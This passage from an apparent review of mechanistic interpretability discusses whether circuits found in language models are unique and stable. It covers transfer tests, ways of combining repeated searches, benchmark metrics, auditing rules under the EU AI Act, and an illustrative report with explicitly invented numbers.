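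| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 28% of the edges came from both single-task circuits, 15% from only the addition circuit and 55% from only the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

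The same study then compared variants of a single task, such as IOI with two or three people. It covered 136 pairs of variants in three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Four of those 7 pairs involved IOI, and the other three involved entity binding.

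Overlap poorly predicted these outcomes. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that did not transfer. A one-way result can mean that one variant requires everything the other requires, and more. For example, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

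The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence here for separate mechanisms, but the comparison did not control for variation between repeated searches. Its allowance for noise came only from resampling the test prompts. A circuit can fail because the search happened to leave out one important edge, so a second circuit for the same variant might also fail.

### A test that separates the cases

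A convincing test would combine the complementary strengths of these studies. It would first run each circuit on every condition, with only that circuit's selected edges active, and compare the loss with that of a second circuit found on the same condition. If the circuits from two conditions each fail on the other condition, but circuits from repeated searches on the same condition work there, the two conditions need different edges. If only one of the circuits works on the other condition, the two also need to be compared at equal size.

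If the circuits do transfer, the next step is to swap internal signals from before the point where the model's answer is determined. In IOI, we could take the signal that controls what head 9.9 attends to when "Mary" comes second, and insert it into a prompt where "Mary" comes first. If the signal represents "the name that appears only once", the head should still attend to "Mary". If it represents "the second name", the head should switch to "John".

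Both steps also need a control in which the researchers already know that the computations differ, preferably inside the same components. Without one, a negative result may only mean that the test is too weak.

| Study | What varied | Circuits run on other conditions | Internal states swapped | Control with a known difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues, copying | Word frequency | Yes, mostly work | Yes, late in the model | Yes |
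| Makou and colleagues, agreement | Word frequency | Yes, work | No | Same control as for copying |
| Wu and colleagues, agreement | Template | One pair of prompts, works one way | No | No |
| Franco and colleagues, IOI | Name order and wording | No | No | No |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | Variants of four tasks | Yes, work both ways in 43 of 136 pairs | No | Partly, with unrelated tasks |
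| Chen and colleagues, IOI | Seed and overlap penalty | No | No | No |

Only the copying circuits have gone through all three steps. The results support treating them as versions of one mechanism, with the reservation that the swap came late. No reported pair of circuits has met all three tests for being different mechanisms.

Chen and colleagues' sheaves are the hardest case to judge, because sheaves A and B came from the same prompts and both answer them perfectly. To tell whether they compute differently, researchers would need prompts on which two methods could give different answers. For example, the XOR network's two circuits agree on all four inputs of the task, but when x = 2 and y = 0, neurons A and B output 0, while neurons C and D output 1. For IOI, such prompts could mention "Mary" and "John" equally often before the final clause, or add a third person. If sheaves A and B consistently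 disagreed on these prompts, that would be direct evidence of different computations.

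## How can a family of circuits be sampled and combined?

Few researchers test pairs of circuits that closely. More often, researchers run a search several times and merge the results into one circuit. The merged circuit's meaning depends on what they changed between runs and on the merging rule.

### Where the runs come from

Rerunning Edge Pruning or DiscoGP with new seeds samples the circuits that training can reach from different starting points. It may miss a circuit that few starting points lead to, even if that circuit is as faithful as the others.

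Bootstrap samples show how much the circuit depends on the particular prompts. Each sample of a large dataset contains about 63% of the original prompts. No sample contains new templates, so the family doesn't show how the circuit would change on them.

A grid of settings varies the researcher's choices, such as the ablation and the threshold. The make-up of the family depends on how many options the grid includes for each choice and how many of the resulting circuits pass the quality check. In Mahale's grid, 52% of the circuits came from one lenient metric out of four.

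The overlap penalty that Chen and colleagues used discourages each search from reusing edges from earlier sheaves. This is the most direct way to find out whether very different circuits exist. But each result depends on the previous ones, so the share of sheaves that contain an edge doesn't estimate how often a fresh search would select it.

None of these procedures gives every faithful circuit the same chance of selection. We can give them equal chances in the XOR network because we can list all 30 faithful circuits. Nobody can make such a list for GPT-2 small, and edges picked at random would almost never form a small faithful circuit. Researchers must therefore use searches, which reach some faithful circuits more easily than others.

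Too few runs can miss some circuits. If a search returns an alternative circuit 5% of the time, 20 independent runs have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of missing it. If the search never returns it, more runs won't help. Runs can also take a lot of compute. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their circuits, with only three draws per condition.

### Five runs and two paths

Suppose that a task needs edge r, which carries a signal from the input to a component. From there, the signal can reach the output along path P or path Q, each of which has two edges. Five runs return r with P three times and r with Q twice. Here is what the common rules for combining them would give:

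| Rule | Result | Does it perform the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection: edges in every run | r | No |
| Union: edges in any run | r, P and Q | Yes |
| Majority vote: edges in more than half of the runs | r and P | Yes |
| Median circuit: the run most similar to the others | r and P | Yes |
| Inclusion frequency: share of runs with each edge | r 100%, P 60%, Q 40% | Depends on the cut-off |

The intersection fails because r alone doesn't reach the output. Researchers often repair an intersection by keeping only edges that lie on a path from input to output. Here, that repair deletes r and leaves nothing, although every run contained r, because it can't restore a missing path. It worked for the 11 edges common to the IOI sheaves because those edges included complete paths.

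The union performs the task, but it does not show that either path would be enough. Majority vote keeps P and drops Q, although Q works just as well. With three equally common paths instead of two, no path would have a majority, so the vote would keep only r.

The median circuit is the one with the highest average overlap with the circuits from the other runs. A run that returned P overlaps 100% with the other two P runs and 20% with the two Q runs, an average of 60%. A run that returned Q averages 40%, so this rule also picks P. The rule's advantage is that it always picks a circuit that a run returned, whereas the other rules can produce combinations that no run returned.

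Inclusion frequencies keep more information, but they describe each edge separately, so they don't show which edges appear together. Every run contains exactly one of P and Q, which suggests that they are substitutes. If they appeared independently, 24% of runs would contain both and another 24% would contain neither.

Five runs are too few to be confident that P and Q tend not to occur together. If P appeared in three of the five runs and Q in two, each chosen independently at random, there would be a 10% chance that no run contained both. With P in 12 of 20 runs and Q in 8, that chance would be about 1 in 126,000.

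Two edges may also rarely appear in the same circuit for reasons unrelated to substitution. A search that keeps a fixed number of edges may have room for only one of two edges with nearly equal scores, and an overlap penalty discourages circuits from sharing edges. A removal test can check whether two edges are substitutes. If P and Q are substitutes, the full model should still perform the task when either one is removed alone but fail when both are removed.

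### Majority vote over repeated ACDC runs

Makou and colleagues combined their repeated ACDC runs on the copying task by majority vote. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and changed transfer efficiency by at most 1.2 points. They conclude that the differences between runs are mainly extraction noise.

If that were true, a majority vote among three runs would help. An edge that each run has an 80% chance of finding would get at least two votes about 90% of the time, while an edge that each run has a 20% chance of including would do so only about 10% of the time. The vote would therefore restore edges that one run missed and remove many that appeared by accident.

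However, the gain in accuracy doesn't rule out interchangeable paths. If the model has two and every run contains one of them, at least two of the three runs must contain the same one. The vote then keeps that path, so voting can improve accuracy whether or not the model has another path that works.

The circuits' performance was more consistent across runs than their edges were. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs for a condition. Yet across the five models, circuits' accuracy on another draw's prompts averaged 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on their own draw.

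### Consensus across pruning thresholds

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) built a consensus by varying only the pruning thresholds. It starts from an attribution graph of how a model processes one prompt. The graph's nodes are learned features, and its weighted edges estimate how strongly one feature directly affects another. The two pruning thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges, set how much of the total influence to keep.

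Parekh computes the graph once, prunes it with several pairs of thresholds, and gives each edge a stability score equal to its inclusion frequency. Edges in every version form the "core", or consensus circuit. Other edges in at least half of the versions are "contingent", and the rest are "noise" to reject. If we applied these labels to the five runs above, r would be core, P contingent and Q noise. An edge with a low score can therefore belong to a working alternative circuit that the search returns less often.

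If the thresholds only become stricter from one version to the next, each version is contained in the previous one, and the consensus is just the smallest version. Parekh avoids this by crossing the thresholds, so that one version keeps few nodes but many of their edges, while another keeps many nodes but few of their edges. With three nested versions, the consensus equalled a single version on all 50 Gemma-2-2B prompts. With nine crossed versions, it did so on only eight of those prompts, and on none of the 20 prompts for Llama-3.2-1B. The crossed versions had an average overlap of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama.

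The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union. To test whether the consensus features affect the answer, Parekh took 20 prompts and replaced these features' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer by an average of 19.4 logits. The shift was 6.8 logits for the same number of random features, 1.6 for features matched on influence, and 34.2 for all features in the union.

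The evidence that the consensus retains most of the graph's influence is less convincing. Parekh measures this as the sum of the absolute edge weights in the circuit divided by the sum for the whole graph. In one analysis, 625 core edges retained 78% of the influence, while about 6,200 contingent edges carried 45%. The two groups share no edges, yet the figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total.

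An edge's stability also partly reflects its influence, because the pruning rule selects edges by influence. Edges that appeared in all 25 versions of a larger grid had about 70 times the average influence of edges that appeared in only one. In a smaller analysis, the correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

When Parekh chose the best single version for each prompt afterwards, that version beat the consensus on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts. A researcher wouldn't know in advance which version would be best, so the consensus may still be a reasonable default.

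Parekh's project page for *The Parliament in the Model* describes a method that varies the thresholds, examples and attribution methods, and keeps edges found in more than half of the runs. The paper's experiments vary only the thresholds and keep only edges that appear in every run. They show how an edge's inclusion depends on pruning, but every pruned version inherits the same errors from the original graph.

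### A guarantee against changes to the examples

*Certified Circuits* adds a mathematical guarantee to inclusion frequencies. It reruns a search after randomly deleting each example with probability p. The method certifies a component as in the circuit if the search selects it with probability above a threshold τ, and as out if the search omits it with probability above τ. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

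The stated theorem is that, with confidence of at least 1 − α, every certified decision stays the same on any dataset within r edits of the original. An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one example. The radius r is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The formula follows from how rarely a small dataset contains an edited example. Suppose τ is 95% and p is 60%. Changing one example can affect only the 40% of samples that keep it, so a selection probability above 95% stays above 55%. With two edits, 64% of samples contain at least one changed example, so the probability could fall below 50%, and the certified radius is therefore 1.

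This argument proves slightly less than the theorem states. It shows that the search would still select the component in most samples, but not that the selection probability would stay above τ. In the example, the probability could fall to 55%, and a new certification would then abstain. An edit could also raise the probability above τ for a component on which the method had abstained, which would add that component to the circuit. The guarantee therefore covers the majority decision for each certified component, not the exact set of components in the circuit.

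The experiments covered three image models (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16) and GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the search for GPT-2. These are the GPT-2 results on prompts of the same kind as those used for the search:

| Task | Certified radius | Edges kept, ordinary EAP-IG | Edges kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 9 | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| IOI with longer prompts | 42 | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Greater-than | 50 | 4.0% | 1.0% |

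All of these circuits had 100% accuracy. Certification reduced their size considerably, although the IOI circuit still had about 4,200 edges. Some of the reduction may come from tuning, because the researchers tried nine combinations of τ and p for each task and reported the most accurate circuit, or the smallest if several tied.

The two largest radii require an edge to be selected in 85% or 90% of samples. With 100 prompts per task and a deletion probability p of 0.99, samples contained one prompt on average, and about 37% contained none. An edge could therefore reach the required rate only if the search also selected it on empty samples. Redrawing those samples would avoid this problem, but it would violate the radius formula's assumption that each example is deleted independently.

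On image tasks, certification also did better than a majority vote over the same samples. It differs from the majority vote in using a stricter threshold, which leaves out components with split votes. This helps when those components are spurious, but it could also remove components that can substitute for each other. With the 60% and 40% frequencies from the earlier example, certification would abstain on both P and Q and keep only r. Certification guarantees only stability, so researchers still have to test whether the circuit works.

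### Combining scores before choosing edges

A researcher can also combine the edge scores from several runs before selecting a single circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, did this with bootstrap samples. They noticed that some edges seem to help the task on one sample and harm it on another. Across ten samples, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 had both positive and negative scores on IOI.

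Their method averages each edge's EAP-IG scores over ten bootstrap samples. It keeps an edge as a candidate only if a confidence interval around that average lies entirely on one side of a threshold. The interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 × σ/√10, where σ is the standard deviation of the edge's ten scores.

This interval is too narrow to show how much the score depends on the prompts. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates that uncertainty. Dividing it by √10 instead measures how precisely ten samples estimate the bootstrap average. With a threshold of zero, an edge with an average score of 0.7σ would pass, although about a quarter of bootstrap samples would give it the opposite sign if the scores were normally distributed.

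Nikankin and colleagues tested the filter with two measures that summarise recovered logit difference across circuit sizes. CPR is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that do the task better than the full model. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises both overshooting and undershooting. These are the validation results, where MCQA and ARC are multiple-choice tasks:

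| Model and task | CPR without filter | CPR with filter | CMD without filter | CMD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

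The bootstrap filter improved CPR (higher is better) in all six cases but worsened CMD (lower is better) in four. It therefore tends to find circuits that favor the right answer more strongly, which often makes them less like the full model. The researchers used other selection rules, without the filter, for their final CMD entries.

Scores from different methods can be combined in the same way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that averaged the scores of three versions of EAP with those of Edge Pruning. For IOI in GPT-2, the entry had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best EAP-IG version, but both had a CMD of 0.03. As with the bootstrap filter, averaging improved task performance without making the circuit match the model more closely.

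Averaging scores also discards which edges appear together. If P scores slightly higher than Q on average and only one fits, the final circuit contains P but doesn't show that Q was an alternative.

### A distribution over circuits

Some newer methods are meant to describe many possible circuits at once. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a "soft circuit", which gives every edge a real-valued score instead of applying a hard cut-off. These scores don't show which combinations of edges work, so they can't replace a distribution over whole circuits.

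In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) calculated such a distribution for units in a small network that predicts the features of animals. They considered every combination of units to keep or set to zero. They started by treating all combinations as equally likely, then gave each a weight of a/(1 − a), where a is its accuracy, and divided the weights by their total to get probabilities. A combination with 95% accuracy is therefore 19 times as probable as one with 50% accuracy.

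We can apply this rule to the earlier example by treating r, P and Q as three parts that are each on or off. Of the eight combinations, three work: r with P, r with Q, and r with both. If these have 95% accuracy and the other five have 50%, the total weight is 3 × 19 + 5 × 1 = 62. The probability that r is on is 58/62, or 94%. For P and Q it is 65% each.

P and Q are now equally likely, so the five runs favored P because of the search or by chance. The evidence that P and Q are substitutes is also different. They can appear together, because nothing penalizes extra parts, but they are both missing only 3% of the time, compared with 13% if they were independent.

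Applying the same rule to all edges of GPT-2 small would be hard even if sampling were efficient. Each edge that has no effect can be on or off, which doubles the number of working circuits. Most of the probability would therefore fall on circuits with thousands of unnecessary edges. To favor small circuits, the researcher would have to change the starting probabilities, and the result would then depend on how strongly they favored small circuits.

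JuntaLearner, the method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, learns a distribution over sets of attention heads in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each head has a trainable number that controls how often the method draws it. At each step, the method patches the heads in several random sets, then raises the probability of drawing heads from the sets whose removal does more damage. It starts with large sets and gradually reduces their size.

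Patching large sets can reveal substitutes. Patching P alone does little damage because Q still works, but patching a set that contains both would disable the task. The method can also hold some later heads at their normal values while it patches earlier ones, which stops a dormant backup from taking over. Holding Q at its normal value wouldn't expose P if Q were already active, since Q would keep sending its normal signal.

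The final output is still one ranking of the heads, and the researcher takes as many from the top as needed. A smaller circuit therefore always lies inside a larger one, so the ranking can't include both r with P and r with Q as alternatives of the same size. The distribution used in training also shifts towards sets with the largest effect, so it doesn't show how common different faithful circuits are.

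### What stability can establish

A circuit can be perfectly stable even when the model contains an equally good alternative. Suppose two heads form an OR gate, and ACDC keeps only the one it tests last. If the testing order is fixed, ACDC keeps the same head on every bootstrap sample of the prompts. That head has an inclusion frequency of 100% and the other 0%, although they are interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* would certify the kept head as in the circuit and the other as out.

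If the researcher also randomised the order, each of the two heads would appear in about half of the runs, and neither would belong to a strict consensus, even though the model was the same. A stable consensus therefore shows that the result is reproducible under the changes the researcher made, but not that the circuit is unique.

A circuit that is stable across examples may also still rely on a feature that all the examples happen to share. If every photograph of a crocodile includes water, a component that detects water may be as stable as one that detects teeth. *Certified Circuits* concludes that its circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts", but the theorem covers only the stability of the search's decisions. Tests on different kinds of images provide separate evidence. In those tests, the certified ResNet-101 circuits were more accurate than ordinary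 ones on all four datasets.

Researchers can test uniqueness by rerunning the search without some or all of the consensus edges, as Chen and colleagues did with the three-edge IOI sheaf. If the search finds another faithful circuit, the excluded edges are not the only way to perform the task under that test.

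## What may be claimed from a discovered circuit, and what should be reported with it?

Searching again without a circuit's edges tests whether anything else in the model could do the same job. That is only one of the things people mean when they say that a circuit "explains" a behaviour. Researchers can make five different claims about a circuit, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of finding other faithful circuits |
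|---|---|---|
| These edges are enough under this ablation | Score on new prompts with only these edges on, beside the score of an empty circuit | None |
| They beat random circuits of the same size | Scores of many random circuits that connect input to output | None |
| The behaviour fails without them | Score of the full model with these edges cut | None for the whole set, but single edges may be replaceable |
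| No other circuit would do | A check of every circuit, or repeated failure to find an alternative | Refutes the claim |
| The intact model uses them | Experiments on signals inside the intact model | Good scores in isolation no longer support the claim |

A sufficiency score means little without the score of an empty circuit, in which every edge carries the replacement signal. Llama's IOI circuits of 3 and 12 edges had the same error, and an empty circuit might have had that error too. Random circuits are also a weak comparison if their edges don't connect the input to the output. Circuits found for other tasks are a stronger comparison than random ones.

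Makou and colleagues tested whether the model fails at their subject-verb agreement task without the circuit. The circuits alone kept an average of 89.5% to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy. Cutting the circuits' edges from the full model reduced its accuracy to at most 0.89%.

Many circuits can pass this removal test. IOI sheaves A and B both pass, although they share few edges. Passing also doesn't mean that every edge is essential, since removing any one of the three core IOI edges from the full model has almost no effect.

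Nobody can check every circuit in GPT-2 small, so the claim that no other circuit would work can only be supported by failed searches. DiscoGP failed to find a good IOI sheaf without the three core edges, but found one once Chen and colleagues split the prompts by name order. A failed search is more convincing if the same method can find the second route in a model known to have two.

An intact model can use several circuits for the same task. The XOR network uses both the circuit with neurons A and B and the one with neurons C and D, and adds their results. But a circuit can also do a task in isolation by a method that the intact model doesn't use, as the three-edge sheaf probably does. Evidence that the model uses a circuit therefore has to come from the intact model. For example, researchers can change a signal on the circuit's edges and check whether the answer changes as the explanation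 predicts.

### One mechanism or many?

Chen and colleagues describe each circuit as "one valid realisation among many" and conclude that the model's computation is distributed. Their best argument is that repeated searches should converge if a task has a single mechanism, but 20 accurate IOI sheaves have only 11 edges in common. They still consider the circuits meaningful and causally relevant, so they don't reject circuit discovery.

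However, those 11 edges alone achieve over 90% accuracy, which is a kind of convergence. Cutting any two of the three core edges also breaks performance on the task, whereas a thoroughly distributed computation should lose accuracy gradually as edges are removed.

Makou and colleagues favor the interpretation that many circuits can represent one mechanism, and that a search draws from a class of interchangeable subgraphs. They say circuits could vary because the search is noisy, because several small circuits fit the same computation, or because the model has several independent pathways. They consider their evidence direct support for the first two explanations but not conclusive for the third.

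Their best argument is that circuits with different edges work on each other's prompts. This also held when they shortened the prompts. In Pythia-160M, removing the ten filler words from the copying task gave circuits whose overlap with the originals was 0.539, but transfer efficiency was 96.7%.

"Interchangeable" here means similar in average accuracy. Mahale objects in *Explanation Multiplicity* that the IOI circuits studied there mostly failed on different prompts, and Makou and colleagues' circuits may do so too. Such circuits may be interchangeable for someone who cares about average accuracy, but not for someone predicting which prompts the model will get wrong.

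Removing parts of several circuits could help decide between the two views. Sheaf A has 1,062 edges that sheaf B lacks, and B has 1,193 that A lacks. If the two are independent pathways, the full model should still perform the task when either group of edges is removed, but fail when both are. The test could still miss independent pathways if a third sheaf keeps the model working after both groups are removed.

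### Does an explanation have to be unique?

After finding 85 error-free circuits in one small network trained on XOR, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations should have to be unique. They count two explanations as incompatible only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or locations. By this definition, a resampling circuit and a zero-ablation circuit need not conflict, because they can explain different things.

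One response is to accept several explanations as long as people can use them to predict and control the model's behaviour. A circuit is a stand-in for a network that is too complicated to understand directly, and it may suit one purpose but not another. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a dispute over a method that finds where a network represents a concept. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the normal mechanism. Its defenders replied, in part, that its explanations still allowed prediction and control. Both sides can be right, because people can control a model without knowing how it normally works.

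Another response is to adopt stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues find causal abstraction more promising because it requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those outside the circuit.

A stricter test can rule out every circuit except the whole network, as it does for the XOR network. If a circuit only has to give the right answer, 30 of the network's 256 circuits pass. If it also has to reproduce the full network's weighted sum on all four input pairs, only the full network passes. That sum is 2 when exactly one input is 1, but either pair of neurons alone, A and B or C and D, can supply only 1. A circuit needs all 12 edges to reach 2 on those input pairs and 0 when both inputs are 1.

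Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring several kinds of evidence at once, as neuroscientists do. This reduces the risk that a circuit passes only because of a weakness in one test, but several circuits could still pass all the tests. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness is achievable. Classical mechanics has a similar ambiguity, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but predict the same observations.

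### Can one circuit cover every phrasing?

Wu and colleagues doubt that one circuit can cover every template of a task, so they caution that an intervention that works on the tested phrasings may fail on new ones. They suggest using the similarity of circuits across templates to judge how far to trust an intervention.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* supports their concern, since circuits did not transfer in both directions for most of its pairs of task variants. But *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that generalizes much further. The circuit could be used to control agreement across templates, and it also worked with new subjects and verbs. Its score stayed between 81% and 88% for most of six changes to the original template, compared with 83% on the original.

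The exception was an adverb placed just before the verb, perhaps because the parts of the circuit that read out the answer depend on a noun phrase there. Signals from other templates worked in the simplest template, but its signals did not work in the others. So one circuit can cover many phrasings, though researchers may not know in advance where it will fail.

Wu and colleagues propose redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would base tasks on the model's computation instead of on human categories. But the definition needs a rule for when two circuits are the same. Searches on identical prompts return different edges, so without such a rule, a new random seed could appear to create a new task. Running each circuit on the other circuit's prompts would be a better test of sameness than comparing edges.

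### When uniqueness matters

Some purposes don't require a unique circuit. The CircuitSteer vectors changed little when the circuits they were derived from changed, so someone who only wants to reduce toxic output can choose any circuit that works.

Removing a behaviour by cutting the edges of one circuit is riskier, because another circuit may still perform it. In the XOR network, cutting neurons A and B leaves C and D, which still solve the task. But a second faithful circuit doesn't always defeat the edit. Cutting sheaf A stops IOI, even though sheaf B can do the task alone. Edge overlap doesn't predict the outcome, since the two circuits in each case share few or no edges.

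The developer therefore has to test the edited model directly, including on templates not used in the search. A new search on the edited model could reveal a remaining route. The developer also has to test the model on other tasks, because a sheaf of 1,000 edges may include many that IOI doesn't need but another task does.

It is harder to justify the claim that a model lacks a route. Suppose a reviewer finds a faithful circuit in a bank's loan model, and the circuit doesn't use the applicant's postcode. The reviewer can't conclude that the postcode has no influence on the model's decisions. If income and postcode often favour the same decision, a search may keep the route from income and drop the route from postcode. The circuit would still predict the model's decisions well, so accurate prediction isn't enough to show that the model lacks a route from postcode.

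Running the full model with only the postcode changed would test the postcode's influence more directly. The reviewer should include applicants near the borderline, because a weak influence may change the decision only for them. The result would still apply only to the kinds of applicant tested.

### How stable is the result?

In their 2026 paper on statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting three kinds of variation. Researchers should rerun the search on bootstrap samples and report the average overlap between the resulting circuits and the variation in their error. They should test other settings and say so if a mechanism appears only under some of them. They should also vary the intervention, for example by changing the amount of noise used to corrupt the prompts.

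They suggest measuring the variation in error with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This can be misleading when errors are small. Two circuits with errors of 1% and 3% have a coefficient of 0.50, while two with errors of 40% and 44% have one of 0.05. The second pair looks ten times as stable, although its errors are further apart and much larger. Reporting the mean and the standard deviation separately avoids the problem.

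Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches per condition, and at least five for models with a billion or more parameters. They also recommend computing the main score with only the selected edges kept. They warn against pooling results from models of different sizes. Across their five models, the share of a circuit's edges common to all conditions had a correlation of 0.96 with circuit size, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01, so the pooled figure mostly reflected differences between models.

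An overlap between two circuits is easier to interpret when it is reported with other overlaps for comparison. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, reports several. On one task, the circuits found before and after rewording the instructions overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65% to 70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than a change of data did. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 24% to 49%, so the search does not return much the same circuit for every task.

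### A rule for filing a claim

Stability matters more when a company uses a circuit as evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs. These requirements do not mention circuits, but Mahale expects providers to offer them as evidence.

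The documentation duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain this duty. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

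Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim based on a circuit is reliable enough to file. The provider first lists every combination of settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each option. A fixed, public program turns each resulting circuit into a statement. The provider then calculates π*, the share of combinations that lead to the most common statement. The claim passes at tolerance α if

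π* ≥ 1 − α.

With a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% of the combinations must lead to the same statement. The provider also reports how often two combinations lead to different statements and how many combinations produced no circuit.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, π* was 0.411, below the 0.80 required at 20%, the loosest tolerance Mahale considered. Less detailed statements scored higher. The simplest one, written for a person affected by a decision, had only two possible versions and still fell short at 0.729.

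The rule's main advantage is that a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But it allows more disagreement than the tolerance suggests. If 80% of combinations give the same statement, two randomly chosen combinations will disagree 32% to 36% of the time, depending on how the other 20% are divided. Mahale defines an audit as two auditors reaching the same conclusion, and a pass at this tolerance would fall well short of that.

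The result also depends on how the provider counts combinations. Suppose ten analyses with resampling place a behaviour in the late layers and ten with zero ablation place it in the early layers, so π* is 0.50. Adding 80 minor variants of the resampling analyses, with the same result, raises π* to 0.90. The claim that the behaviour is in the late layers now passes at a tolerance of 10%, although the two ablations still give different results. Giving each ablation equal total weight would prevent this.

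A vague claim can pass too easily because random circuits may also lead to it, as the largest random circuits did in Mahale's study. A filing should therefore include π* for random circuits. If this value is about as high as the one for the discovered circuits, the agreement comes from the wording of the claim rather than from what the searches found.

### What benchmarks reward

Researchers learn little about uniqueness or stability from a search method's benchmark score. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. It introduced the CMD score, for which 0 is best. For IOI in GPT-2 small, five methods score 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. These scores don't measure whether the five methods find the same edges.

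Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks such as MIB reward small circuits on the assumption that compression leads to a unique core. The objection is only partly fair to MIB's CMD metric, because two methods that find completely different circuits can both get a perfect score. It applies better to another part of MIB, where Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and measure how often a method ranks an edge in this circuit above an edge outside it. If the model also contains a second route, a method loses points for finding it.

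CMD also depends very little on small circuits. It weights each range of sizes by its width, so sizes between 50% and 100% of the edges account for half of the total. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with 1% of the edges or fewer, and everything with 2% or more. Its CMD would be about 0.014, better than any method's score for IOI in GPT-2 small. Yet 1% of that model's edges is about 325, roughly the size of many published circuits. Someone who plans to interpret a circuit of that size should look at that circuit's own score, not the method's CMD.

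### Making a claim auditable

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single paper often doesn't contain enough information to judge a claim. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison.

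They propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, failed replications and criticisms at any time. Common lessons would become guidelines, such as testing a method on random models and reporting negative cases. They also want a system that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If a later study showed that an ablation was misleading, readers could find every circuit claim that depends on it.

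The proposal is untested, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. They therefore want guidelines to set minimum requirements and stay open to revision. For circuits, this means publishing the edge list, prompts, settings and failed searches along with the score.

### A model report

The following report describes an imaginary IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. All the numbers are invented.

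| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | These 300 edges are enough to choose the right name on prompts from 15 templates when all other edges carry signals from corrupted prompts. |
| Search | EAP-IG with five steps and greedy selection, on 1,000 prompts. The corrupted prompts replace the repeated name with a third name. |
| Faithfulness | On 2,000 new prompts, accuracy is 97%, compared with 99% for the full model and 50% for an empty circuit. The circuit recovers 88% of the logit difference. Only the 300 selected edges are on. |
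| Other ablations | Accuracy is 93% under mean ablation and 52% under zero ablation, so the circuit is not a sheaf. |
| Comparison circuits | Accuracy is 49% to 53% for 100 random connected circuits of 300 edges, and 56% for an agreement circuit of the same size. |
| Removal | Cutting the 300 edges lowers the full model's accuracy to 54%. No single edge lowers it by more than 1 point. |
| Stability | Across 20 bootstrap samples, the average overlap is 0.62, compared with 0.005 by chance. Accuracy averages 96%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. |
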